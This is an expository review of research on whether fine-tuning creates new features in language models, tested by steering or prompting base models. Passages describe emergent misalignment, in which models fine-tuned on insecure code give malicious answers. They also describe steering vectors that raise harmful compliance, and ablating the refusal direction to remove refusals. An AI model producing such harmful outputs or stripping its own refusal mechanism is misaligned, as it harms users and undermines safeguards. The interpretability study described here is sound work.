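# Testing whether fine-tuning created a new feature by steering or prompting the base model

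## What does it mean for a fine-tuned feature to be new?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers usually build one in two stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting model continues documents well but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. During fine-tuning, developers train the network further on a smaller, more deliberately chosen dataset, and it then shows behaviours that were rare or absent before. These may include answering as an assistant, declining some requests, or working through a mathematics problem at length.

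Researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning builds new mechanisms and how much it activates ones that pretraining left in place. One proposed way to find out is a functional elicitation test, in which the experimenter tries to make the base model show the fine-tuned behaviour through a limited intervention, such as a prompt or a small change to its internal activity. If the intervention succeeds, that counts as evidence that the feature behind the behaviour is not new. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning in question. It is usually a purely pretrained model, although some studies start from one that has already had chat training.

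### Fine-tuning, features and steering

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to give high probability to a set of demonstration answers. It is called distillation when another model, usually a stronger one, wrote the demonstrations. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training raises the probability of the high-scoring ones, often with a penalty for drifting far from the base model. Knowing whether a model was trained with SFT or RL does little to settle whether a feature is new. Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that demonstrations can come from anywhere, including searches and stronger models that reach answers the base model would almost never produce.

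LoRA (low-rank adaptation) determines which numbers change during fine-tuning, and it works with either kind of training. It freezes each weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. For a square matrix with 1,536 rows and a rank r of 8, the correction has 24,576 trainable numbers, compared with about 2.4 million in W. Whatever the method, subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights gives the weight difference. This is often called a task vector or chat vector, but it differs from the steering vectors described below.

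Most current language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds its output to. The values the network computes on a given input are its activations. A feature is a property of the input, or of the text in progress, that the model represents internally and that later computation can read. It is usually a direction in the activations, and the further the activations extend along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes a direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, that becomes active when the user states something false.

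A steering vector is a vector that experimenters add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. An extracted vector requires no training. Experimenters take the model's average activations on text that shows the behaviour and subtract its average activations on general text. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), adding such vectors made reasoning models express uncertainty and test examples more often, and subtracting them had the opposite effect. A variant, the in-context task vector, comes from activations recorded while the model reads examples of a task in its prompt. To make a trained vector, experimenters instead use gradient descent to adjust its entries until the model reproduces example outputs or earns a reward.

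### The criterion

Let 𝓘 be a set of allowed interventions, S(i) the base model's degree of success under an intervention i, and τ the lowest degree that counts as success. A feature of the fine-tuned model is new relative to 𝓘 and τ if no intervention in 𝓘 makes the base model compute or use it to that degree:

S(i) < τ for every i in 𝓘.

The claim that a feature is new has no definite meaning without 𝓘, the set of allowed interventions. If 𝓘 contains every possible change to the weights, nothing that fine-tuning produces is new, because fine-tuning is itself such a change. If 𝓘 is empty, every behaviour that the base model doesn't show by default is new, including behaviours that a one-line instruction would bring out. Informative versions of the test lie between these extremes and differ in their intervention budget, meaning how much information or freedom the intervention has. In Qwen2.5-1.5B,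 a small open model, one steering vector has 1,536 entries, one vector for every layer comes to about 40,000 numbers, and a rank-8 LoRA on all the linear maps has 9.2 million. The natural unit for prompts is the token, and converting to bits allows a comparison between prompts and these numerical interventions.

The threshold matters just as much. Li and Liu observe that a language model's output function gives some positive probability to almost any sequence of tokens. If any probability above zero counted as success, almost no behaviour could be new. They therefore ask what a model can produce in practice, which they call its "accessible support". This depends on the base model, the sampling method, the signal that identifies a good answer, and the computing budget. For example, if the base model gives a certain kind of answer once in a hundred attempts, a single attempt will almost certainly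 miss it, but 200 attempts have about an 87% chance of producing it at least once. Two experimenters who allow different numbers of attempts can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, each correct for the number of attempts allowed.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, define the allowed set differently. Borrowing terms from Aristotle, they say that adaptation "actualizes" a capacity if one vector per layer, the same for every input, is enough to produce it on inputs absent from training. If the gain holds only for the training items, the model has "memorized" them. This criterion permits an intervention inside the network, while Li and Liu's regime of rare but reachable behaviours depends on repeated sampling from the outside. A behaviour that 10,000 samples would not reveal may still appear with a suitable vector, so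 a behaviour that is new under one criterion may not be new under the other.

### Computing a feature and using it

"Compute" and "use" mean different things here. A base model computes a feature if it produces the corresponding activation on the right inputs, and it uses the feature if its later layers turn that activation into the behaviour. For example, a base model would compute a feature for false statements if the feature's direction became active after "The Moon is larger than the Earth" but not after a true sentence. It would use the feature if that activation caused the model to correct the error.

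Information that can be decoded from a model's activations may play no part in producing its behaviour, a point that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats as a general principle. To test whether it does, researchers remove or alter the information and check whether the later computation changes as expected. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) applies this test to a language model that had to infer its dialogue partner's expertise. Probes (simple classifiers that read a property from activations) could detect the partner's expertise in early layers, but replacing the information there had no effect on the output. The information began to affect the output only past the midpoint of the network.

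Fine-tuning can also stop a model from using information that it still computes. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) trained models to stop producing a certain kind of story. The behaviour almost disappeared, yet at the lower learning rate no version of the training removed a meaningful amount of the relevant information from the activations. The result at the higher rate was similar but weaker. These models also needed much less data than a control model to relearn the behaviour. This evidence is old for the field and concerns removing a behaviour, but it makes it plausible that fine-tuning can also connect an existing activation to a new one.

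*Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned a model to detect vectors injected into its own activations. For both the base model and the fine-tuned one, the researchers fitted a simple map that predicts what an injected vector becomes later in the network. The two maps worked about equally well (a cosine similarity of 0.79 for the base model and 0.83 for the fine-tuned one, where 1 means identical direction). But they predicted different directions, and only the perturbation predicted for the fine-tuned model triggered detection. The researchers concluded that training had redirected an existing pathway towards a new readout. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar finding about backtracking, in which a model reconsiders a line of reasoning.

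Conversely, the later layers of a base model may respond correctly to an activation that the earlier layers never produce at the right moment. Steering tests for this response because the experimenter supplies the activation. Successful steering is therefore evidence that the base model can use the feature, but not that it computes the feature unaided. A prompt leaves the model to produce the activation itself, so it can provide evidence that the model both computes and uses the feature, provided that recordings confirm that the prompted behaviour uses the same feature.

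The criterion counts a feature as new if "no intervention makes the base model compute or use it." Taken literally, this wording supports a lenient reading, on which a feature is not new if some allowed intervention makes the base model either compute it or use it. On a strict reading, a feature is not new only if some allowed intervention makes the base model do both.

| Base model computes it | Base model uses it | Lenient reading | Strict reading | What fine-tuning had to supply |
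|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Not new | Not new | At most a more reliable trigger |
| Yes | No | Not new | New | The link from activation to behaviour |
| No | Yes | Not new | New | The production of the activation on the right inputs |
| No | No | New | New | Both |

The two readings give the same verdict on the first and last rows but different verdicts on the mixed ones. Philosophers and neuroscientists have debated a related point, whether information must be used to count as a representation. According to *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of concepts of representation, information held in one area in a convenient format may not count as a representation if no other part of the system receives it. The philosopher Harding's Use Criterion, as described in *Representation in large language models* (2025), likewise requires that the system use the information to perform the task.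 Anyone who accepts this requirement will lean towards the strict reading in the second row, because on that view the base model did not yet have a representation of anything. But the table's last column is more informative about what fine-tuning does than either verdict, and it would help if studies reported the two achievements separately.

Filling in the table is hard because the tests can give misleading results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) covers image models trained to count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count with high accuracy from positions that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swapping activations changed the answer even though probes found little information about the count there. So a weak probe result is poor evidence that a base model does not compute something.

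### Recovery

Most studies report success as recovery, the share of the performance gap between base and fine-tuned model that an intervention on the base model closes:

R = (score with intervention − base score) / (fine-tuned score − base score).

Suppose a base model solves 20% of a set of problems, the fine-tuned model solves 80%, and the base model with a steering vector solves 65%. The vector closes 45 points of the 60-point gap, so R is 75%. The underlying feature is not new relative to this intervention if the threshold is 50%, but it still could be if the threshold is 80%.

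R has no fixed minimum or maximum. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) steered base models towards the behaviour of versions trained for reasoning and compared their scores on mathematics problems. In one pair, R was about −3%, because steering lowered the base model's score from 45.6 to 44.0, while the fine-tuned model scored 94.3. In another, R was about 107%, because steering raised the base model's score from 28.8 to 39.2, slightly above the fine-tuned model's 38.5. The base and fine-tuned models in this second pair were less than ten points apart, so a one-point change in the steered model's score would move R by about ten percentage points, compared with about two in the first pair. R is therefore hard to interpret without the three scores used to calculate it.

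"Recovery" also doesn't always refer to the same formula. *Steering off Course* (2025) defines "performance recovery" as the accuracy under steering divided by the accuracy that the same model reaches with five worked examples in its prompt. If the model in the invented example reached 75% with five examples, steering would score 65/75, or 87%. An intervention that did nothing would score 20/75, or 27%, whereas the formula above gives zero.

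### What a success settles and what a failure leaves open

A fine-tuned feature is not new, relative to a set of interventions, if at least one of them elicits the behaviour from the base model. A single success is enough to show this, provided it is confirmed on inputs that were not used to find the intervention. Showing that the feature is new requires ruling out every intervention in the set, which is infinite if it includes all possible vectors. A failed experiment rules out only the interventions that the experimenter tried.

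Results from Gröger and colleagues show how large this difference can be. They tried to induce nine behaviours in 18 models, first with three kinds of extracted vector and then with trained vectors added at the same place. The best extracted vector reached an average adherence to the target behaviour of 0.17, and the trained vectors reached 0.68. A team that had stopped after the first experiment might have concluded that the models could not be steered into most of these behaviours. Venhoff and colleagues are similarly unsure why their method recovered little in some model pairs. Fine-tuning may have changed the mechanism, or their optimisation may have failed to find good vectors.

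Under this criterion, enlarging the set of interventions can turn a new feature into one that is not new, but never the reverse. Raising the threshold can only turn a feature that is not new into a new one. A finding that a feature is new is therefore provisional, and better search methods will overturn some of these findings. A finding that a feature is not new remains valid for the stated set and threshold, but it becomes less interesting as interventions are allowed more trained parameters, since one with millions of them can carry a good deal of information of its own. Even success with a small intervention leaves a question open, because steering can show that a direction affects the behaviour without showing which operation it performs. Hu and colleagues describe this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role.

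### Why inspection alone does not settle the matter

Model diffing compares the internals of two models directly. One of its main tools is the crosscoder, a small network trained to describe the activations of both models with a shared dictionary of concepts. Each entry in the dictionary has one strength on a given input and two directions, one for each model. If the direction for the base model shrinks to zero length, the concept appears to exist only in the fine-tuned model.

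Minder and colleagues showed that features that appear to exist only in the chat model are often present in the base model too. The standard crosscoder's training objective penalizes the length of every direction. When a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, training can reduce the total loss by removing the base direction, even though this makes the reconstruction slightly worse. Sometimes the base model's version of the concept is also spread over other entries. To detect both problems, the researchers measured how much of the base model's activations each supposedly chat-only direction could explain. In Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder had produced 3,176 supposedly chat-only entries, and most of them failed this check. A crosscoder that keeps only the most active entries and has no length penalty did much better.

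Even the improved method cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that now fires on different inputs, as its authors acknowledge. They also tested whether their concepts affect predictions by adding them to the base model's activations and passing the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. With the full dictionary, this removed 78% of the difference from the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens of a response and 59% over whole responses. Because the experiment used the chat model's layers, it could not show how the base model's own layers would process the same activations, which would require an intervention on the base model.

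The larger issue is whether fine-tuning selects among abilities that a model already has or adds to them. Many studies have favoured selection, though Minder and colleagues consider conclusive evidence elusive. For one common form of RL there is a theoretical argument on the same side. Li and Liu start from an objective that rewards good answers and penalises distance from the base model, and the ideal solution is

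q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Here p₀ is the base model's probability of answer y to prompt x, R is now the reward rather than recovery, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Training of this kind multiplies existing probabilities. If the base model gives a bad answer a thousand times the probability of a good one, the good answer becomes more likely once its reward is higher by more than about 6.9β, and the change can look sudden. An answer with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero. The argument weakens as training moves further from the base model, or when search, tools or a teacher's demonstrations supply answers that the model would not have produced.

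If fine-tuning mostly selects among abilities the base model already has, then the base model's test score understates what someone could get out of it with an easily computed steering vector or a good prompt, and a safety evaluation of the base model should include steering and prompting. If fine-tuning adds abilities, even a thorough examination of the base model will miss them, so evaluators also need to examine the fine-tuning data and rewards.

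## What happens when a chat model's activation vectors are added to its base model?

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, credit Kissane and colleagues with showing in 2024 that a refusal vector computed from a chat model also induces refusal when added to its base model. Researchers had commonly assumed that chat models learn to refuse harmful requests during fine-tuning, since pretraining only teaches a model to continue text. If that were true, the vector should have little effect on the base model.

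### Extracting the vector and adding it

The usual recipe is a difference of means. The experimenter runs a model on a set H of harmful requests and a set N of harmless ones, and records the activation h(x) for each request x at one layer and one token position, usually near the end of the prompt. The refusal vector is

r = (average of h(x) over H) − (average of h(x) over N).

Averaging smooths out whatever varies within each set, such as the topic of a particular request. Subtraction then removes what the two sets have in common, such as being instructions in English. This leaves the systematic differences between the sets, which should include harmfulness but can also include accidental differences in vocabulary or length.

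To steer, the experimenter replaces the activation h at the same layer with

h + αr

at every token position, where the multiplier α sets the strength. With α = 1, this moves the average harmless request to where the average harmful request lies at that layer. The later layers then process the altered activations with their own unchanged weights. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), early versions of the recipe used a single pair of texts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and later ones average over larger datasets.

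A vector from one model can mean something in the other because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the same layer tends to encode information in similar ways in both. This match isn't guaranteed. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can shift the layer and token position where the refusal direction is found. That study started from a chat model, Llama-2-7b-chat, but the same shift could make a transfer test fail because the experimenter chose the wrong layer. Extracted vectors are also unreliable in general. Those that Gröger and colleagues tested were almost as effective as trained vectors at making models write bullet points, but did nothing to make them answer in French.

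### Refusal in three pairs of models

The 2024 experiment covered three base models and a chat version of each: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B, and LLaMA 1 7B, whose chat version, Vicuna 7B, was built by other developers. The researchers extracted a refusal vector from each of the six models using 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They then gave the models 100 harmful requests and counted a response as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

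A base model needs some sign that it is continuing a conversation. Qwen's base model handled the chat version's prompt format without difficulty, which raises some doubt about whether it really had no chat training. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense in the chat format, so the researchers changed the format slightly. They omitted Vicuna's usual introductory text for LLaMA 1 because it describes a helpful assistant and might have led the base model to act like one.

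Even without steering, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for the chat models. Steering raised the base models' rate to over 88%. If that figure is an average, steering closed about 95% of the gap. The researchers tried both the chat model's vector and the base model's own, and in Qwen and Gemma the resulting refusals differed only slightly in wording.

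A model that refused everything would score 100% on harmful requests, so the researchers also steered the base models on harmless requests, which also got refusals. This is a cleaner test of whether the vector causes refusal, because the base models had no reason to decline. It also shows that the vector reproduces little of the chat model's behaviour. A chat model refuses only some requests, whereas adding a constant vector pushes the base model towards refusal on every request. Any ability to tell which requests to refuse must come from the base model's own computation.

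The LLaMA 1 base model also refused about half of the harmful requests, but in short, blunt sentences, while Vicuna gave long moral explanations. Steering the base model with either Vicuna's vector or its own still induced refusals, but its own vector often produced what the researchers call an "incompetent refusal", in which the model says it does not understand or is not capable. Removing the refusal direction, a test of whether refusal depends on it, nearly eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models but not in LLaMA 1. The researchers concluded that chat training had strengthened an existing mechanism in Qwen and Gemma and might have changed it more substantially in LLaMA 1. They also noted that LLaMA 1 often gave poor answers of every kind, so its general weakness could explain part of the difference.

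Counting stock phrases cannot distinguish between the two kinds of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of requests that models decline, including unsafe, incomplete and unanswerable ones. The directions behind these refusals differed but shared a substantial component. Steering along different directions produced similar refusal rates and mainly changed how the models expressed the refusal. A base model that matches its chat version's refusal rate may therefore be refusing for a different reason.

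### What the source of the vector shows

Adding a chat model's vector to the base model tests only whether the base model can use the feature, because the chat model supplied the activation. If the steering works, that is enough to show that the feature predates fine-tuning under the lenient reading of the criterion, but not under the strict one.

A vector from the base model is more informative, because it can only reflect differences in that model's activations. If adding it induces refusal, the base model computes some difference between harmful and harmless requests, and its later layers can turn that difference into refusal. But the average activations for any two sets of prompts differ somewhat, and the experimenter chooses α, so the difference could be too weak to affect the output without amplification.

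In tests by Du and colleagues, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones before any intervention, so it already distinguished between them and sometimes acted on the distinction. This doesn't establish that the base model uses the same feature as the chat model, since it might respond to a different property that harmful requests tend to have.

### Are these really base models?

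Several researchers objected that the Qwen and Gemma base models may have learned refusal from chat-like text during pretraining. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Such filtering removes documents in which someone complies with a harmful request, so refusals become more likely in the documents that remain. Qwen2's developers used earlier Qwen models to write some of its pretraining data and also mixed in instruction data. They may have done something similar for its predecessor, Qwen 1.5, though how they trained that model is less clear. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, ordinary web text has also contained its answers.

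LLaMA 1 partly answers this objection. Its developers collected its web text before ChatGPT's release, and its other sources, such as books and code, are unlikely to contain many refusals in ChatGPT's style. The model still refused about half of the harmful requests. However, the base and chat mechanisms matched least well in LLaMA 1. It is therefore evidence that pretraining on ordinary text can produce refusals, but much weaker evidence that those refusals use the chat model's feature.

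A further check used Pythia 12B, which was pretrained on a public dataset called the Pile. With simple labels for the user and the assistant, it refused 13% of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. Adding Vicuna's introductory text, which describes a curious user talking to a helpful and polite AI assistant, raised the refusal rate to 100%, although some of these refusals were incompetent. One explanation is that a base model predicts how a document would continue, people in documents often say they can't help or don't know how, and describing an assistant makes such a reply more likely. The 100% figure alone does not show that Pythia distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would have scored the same.

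The jump from 13% to 100% also shows how much a base model's refusal rate depends on its prompt. The introductory text is itself an intervention, so if an experimenter combines it with a steering vector, both count toward the intervention budget.

If the Qwen base model learned to refuse from chat-like text that contaminated its pretraining data, a successful test still shows that chat fine-tuning did not create the feature, but not that the model learned it from ordinary human writing. Testing where the feature came from requires a model with known pretraining data, and the available ones, such as Pythia and LLaMA 1, are old and comparatively weak.

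### Truthfulness transfers and refusal mostly does not

Researchers can also add a base model's vectors to its fine-tuned version, to test whether fine-tuning preserved a feature that the base model already had. Du and colleagues tested this for truthfulness and refusal, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and further-trained versions of it.

For truthfulness, they subtracted a model's average activation on false statements from its average on true ones. The statements covered cities, Spanish words, inventors, animals, chemical symbols and general science. To steer, they gave the model a prompt with two true and two false examples, each labelled, followed by a new statement to judge. They measured the difference P between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE". For false statements, the effect of steering towards "TRUE" was

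(P after steering − P before) / (1 − P before).

For example, if P rises from −0.8 to 0.7, the effect is 1.5/1.8, or 0.83. A value of 1 would mean that the steered model always gave "TRUE" a probability of 1. A corresponding formula measures the effect of steering the model towards "FALSE" on true statements.

The base model's vector had effects between 0.61 and 0.83 in the base model, depending on the subject of the statements. In the Instruct version, Meta's chat model, the same vector had effects between 0.66 and 0.90, and the chat model's own vector had effects between 0.62 and 0.88. The two vectors' effects differed by at most 0.04 on any subject. Results for Mistral 7B were similar. A simple classifier built from the base model's direction also identified true statements in the chat model's activations about as accurately as one built from the chat model's own direction.

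This is about as clear a case of a feature that existed before fine-tuning as these methods can provide. The base model distinguishes true statements from false ones, its later layers use that distinction to answer, and fine-tuning left the direction largely unchanged. However, the answers come from a narrow task with examples in the prompt. A model that can label statements correctly may still assert falsehoods in conversation, and fine-tuning could change how the model behaves in conversation by adding something this test would miss.

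For refusal, the base and fine-tuned directions in Llama 3.1 8B had very low cosine similarity, meaning that they were close to perpendicular. Du and colleagues added refusal vectors to several fine-tuned models on 100 harmless requests and recorded how often each model refused:

| Fine-tuned model | No vector | Its own vector | Its base model's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 1% | 100% | 85% |
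| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B chat version | 2% | 75% | 9% |

The base model's vector did little in three of the four models. The researchers selected the same layer for the base and chat versions of each model, so a layer mismatch is not a good explanation. In Qwen and Gemma, they also selected the same token position.

The exception is the Llama model with only supervised fine-tuning, where the base model's vector induced refusal in 85% of cases, compared with 59% in the base model itself. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning made the model prone to refuse, and that the preference training used for the Instruct model later reduced this tendency. The comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, because the two models come from different developers who used different data. But it does show that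 fine-tuning doesn't always lead to a low transfer rate.

### What the asymmetries imply

Du and colleagues say that refusal vectors transfer from the fine-tuned model to the base model but not in the other direction. They measured only transfer from the base model to the fine-tuned model and took the other result from the 2024 experiment. Both studies include the Qwen and Gemma pairs, so their results can be compared, though the researchers used different prompts to extract the vectors.

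The criterion concerns interventions on the base model, so the successful transfer from chat to base bears on it directly. That result indicates that the base model could already use the chat model's refusal feature. The failed transfer from base to chat concerns what happened afterwards. The direction that best separates harmful from harmless requests in the base model no longer triggers refusal in most of the chat models.

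Both can be true if a base model has several internal routes to a refusal. It might refuse a request because the request is dangerous, because it is confusing, or because the model cannot do it. Chat training could strengthen one route and weaken the others. The chat model's vector would then still work in the base model, while the base model's vector, which mixes the routes, would have little effect in the chat model. This conjecture would also explain LLaMA 1's incompetent refusals. Alternatively, chat models may need a stronger or more exact signal to refuse, because their developers also train them not to refuse harmless requests.

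Factual knowledge shows the opposite asymmetry. Du and colleagues studied it with activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run. They paired true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the model on the false statement, inserted an activation from the true one at a single layer and token position, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The positions and layers where patching affected the answer were nearly the same in the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, with correlations between 0.98 and 1.00 across seven datasets.

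The researchers then patched activations from each model into the other. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the fine-tuned model, but those from the fine-tuned model often failed in the base model. They report these results in words and heat maps, without success rates.

| What the researchers transferred | From base to fine-tuned model | From fine-tuned to base model |
|---|---|---|
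| Truthfulness vector | Works | Not measured |
| Refusal vector | Mostly fails | Works in the 2024 experiment |
| Activations carrying a fact | Almost always works | Often fails |

The last row is the best candidate here for something new, and the new part seems to be the encoding. The base model correctly answers that Paris is in France when it computes the fact itself, but it often cannot use the fine-tuned model's representation of that fact. Du and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning keeps the old representations and develops additional ones. Whether an additional representation counts as a new feature depends on whether features are distinguished by the property they represent or by the direction that encodes it, which the criterion does not specify.

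A failed patch is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because patching replaces the whole activation vector, which carries much more than the fact in question. The base model may fail because some unrelated part of the fine-tuned activation disrupts its later layers. Transferring only the part that carries the fact might succeed.

### Steering a pretrained model towards the assistant

Refusal is one habit of a character that chat training teaches a model to play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents the whole character. They prompted chat models to play 275 roles, such as a jester, an editor and a ghost, and recorded average activations over the responses. They then subtracted the average for fully played roles from the average for the models' default behaviour, and called the resulting vector the Assistant Axis. Like the refusal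 direction, it is a difference of means, but with the default assistant in place of harmful requests.

They extracted this vector from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the corresponding pretrained models. Those models do not reliably take turns in a conversation, so the researchers had them complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times each at every steering strength. Another language model sorted the completions into categories.

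Steering towards the assistant made both models describe supportive and professional occupations, including therapist and consultant, more often. Mentions of a religious or spiritual purpose fell significantly. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Other effects differed by model. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less curious and creative.

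The pretrained models responded to the chat model's vector, but mostly by describing themselves as helpful humans. Lu and colleagues infer that the assistant inherits traits from human characters already in the base model and that fine-tuning later adds associations such as being an AI. On this view, part of the direction's meaning comes from pretraining and part from fine-tuning, so the "assistant feature" shouldn't be classed as simply old or new. The experiment measured shifts in self-description and did not compare the steered models with their chat versions on any task, so it can't show how much of the assistant's behaviour the vector recovers. Both pretrained models also came out after ChatGPT, so chat-like text in their training data may have contributed to the effect.

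The researchers had the pretrained Gemma model read the responses that its chat version had written in the different roles. The main directions along which its activations varied from role to role were nearly identical to the chat model's. The pretrained model therefore represents differences between characters when it reads their responses. But because the chat model wrote the text, the result does not show that the pretrained model would produce the same characters unprompted.

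### Vectors from narrow fine-tuning

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on insecure code led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The training data contained nothing about topics such as ruling the world, so the model seems to have already been capable of the broad misbehaviour. Steering can test this, and examples in a prompt can sometimes produce a similar effect without a vector.

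Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned six models on insecure code. They gave each model and its fine-tuned version the same coding requests, subtracted the original activations from the fine-tuned ones, and averaged the differences. They then added these averages to the original model's activations at a few layers. The paper explicitly counts models that had already had instruction training as "base" models, and three of the six have "Instruct" or an equivalent label in their names. Successful steering can therefore show that training on insecure code did not create the feature, but it can't show that pretraining did.

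They measured the share of responses to harmful requests that were both harmful and coherent. The figures below are for StrongREJECT, a set of 313 such requests, with recovery R calculated from the three scores:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Original model with vectors | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% | 158% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% | 149% |
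| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 118% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% | 278% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% | −865% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% | −1,138% |

In the last two models, fine-tuning slightly lowered the rate of harmful responses while steering raised it, so R is meaningless. On a second benchmark, HEx-PHI, fine-tuning raised the rate in all six models and steering again raised it more, so steering does not simply reproduce the fine-tuned model. The steered models also inserted less irrelevant code into their harmful answers than the fine-tuned models did, which suggests that the vectors carried the broad effect of the training more than its narrow subject.

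The experiment may mostly have measured weakened refusal rather than emergent misalignment, because its benchmarks, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, consist of direct requests for harmful help. Emergent misalignment originally meant malicious answers to open-ended questions, and a model can give those while still refusing direct requests for harmful help.

A control with secure code strengthens this suspicion. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on secure code, it gave harmful responses to 9.9% of the StrongREJECT requests, half the rate after insecure code. So a good part of the fine-tuning effect doesn't depend on the code being insecure. Yet adding the vectors from this secure-code model to the original model produced no harmful responses. This shows that not every fine-tuning difference has the same effect when added to the original. It also shows that fine-tuning can change a model's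 behaviour without the extracted vectors reproducing any of the change.

Vectors made by subtracting one model's activations from another's necessarily contain information from the fine-tuned model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) instead used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large dictionary of directions. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, then searched its 2.1 million directions for those that became more active after GPT-4o learned to give bad advice or write insecure code. From 1,000 candidates, they kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment when added to the model.

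The strongest feature activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, and the researchers call it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, while subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The researchers used the fine-tuned models only to help select the direction, so it is harder to argue that adding the vector introduced the feature to the original model.

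The original GPT-4o could therefore already use the feature. Fine-tuning appears to have made it active in more situations, and this began before the behaviour changed. When only 5% of the training examples contained insecure code or bad health advice, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, but the model still scored zero for misalignment.

No single direction fully reproduced the behaviour of the fine-tuned models. Adding the toxic persona direction made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while adding a direction for sarcasm and satire led to false answers. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice showed different mixtures of misbehaviour. Each feature may have existed before fine-tuning, while the combination is specific to it.

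Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these personas during pretraining and that fine-tuning amplified them because the personas made the bad answers in the training data more likely. The documents that activate the toxic persona fit this account. But the "original" GPT-4o was already a chat model, and the researchers did not steer a purely pretrained version, so their steering results show only that the feature existed before the fine-tuning on bad advice and insecure code.

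## Can steering make a base model reason like a model trained to reason?

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers usually train them either by distillation from a stronger reasoning model or by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answers and assigns the reward. Either method can add tens of percentage points to a base model's score on mathematics problems. Researchers can steer the base model to estimate how much of that gain its own layers can produce.

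### Backtracking in Llama

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* compares five distilled reasoning models with five ordinary models. The reasoning models backtracked (abandoned one approach for another) more, and their responses were nearly twice as long.

Ward and colleagues looked for the source of this behaviour in two models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the base model, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training Llama on solutions from its much larger R1 model. The distilled model answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked. The researchers then ran both models on the resulting text. For each model, they computed a vector by averaging the layer-10 activations at tokens shortly before a backtracking sentence and subtracting the average over all the text. The best positions were about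 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually at the start of the previous sentence, so the vectors capture something that precedes the word "Wait" rather than the word itself.

Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model made it backtrack about as much as adding the distilled model's own vector did, but neither vector made the base model backtrack. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, so they probably capture much the same thing.

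The researchers compared adding the base model's backtracking vector to the distilled model's activations with adding five other things: the average activation, random noise, a scaled copy of each activation, a vector for deduction and a vector for setting up a problem. The backtracking vector had a clearly larger effect than any of them. Noise did make the distilled model write "Wait" somewhat more often, which suggests that a model trained this way starts backtracking fairly easily. The backtracking vector doesn't directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but" at the output, so the distilled model's later layers must turn it into backtracking.

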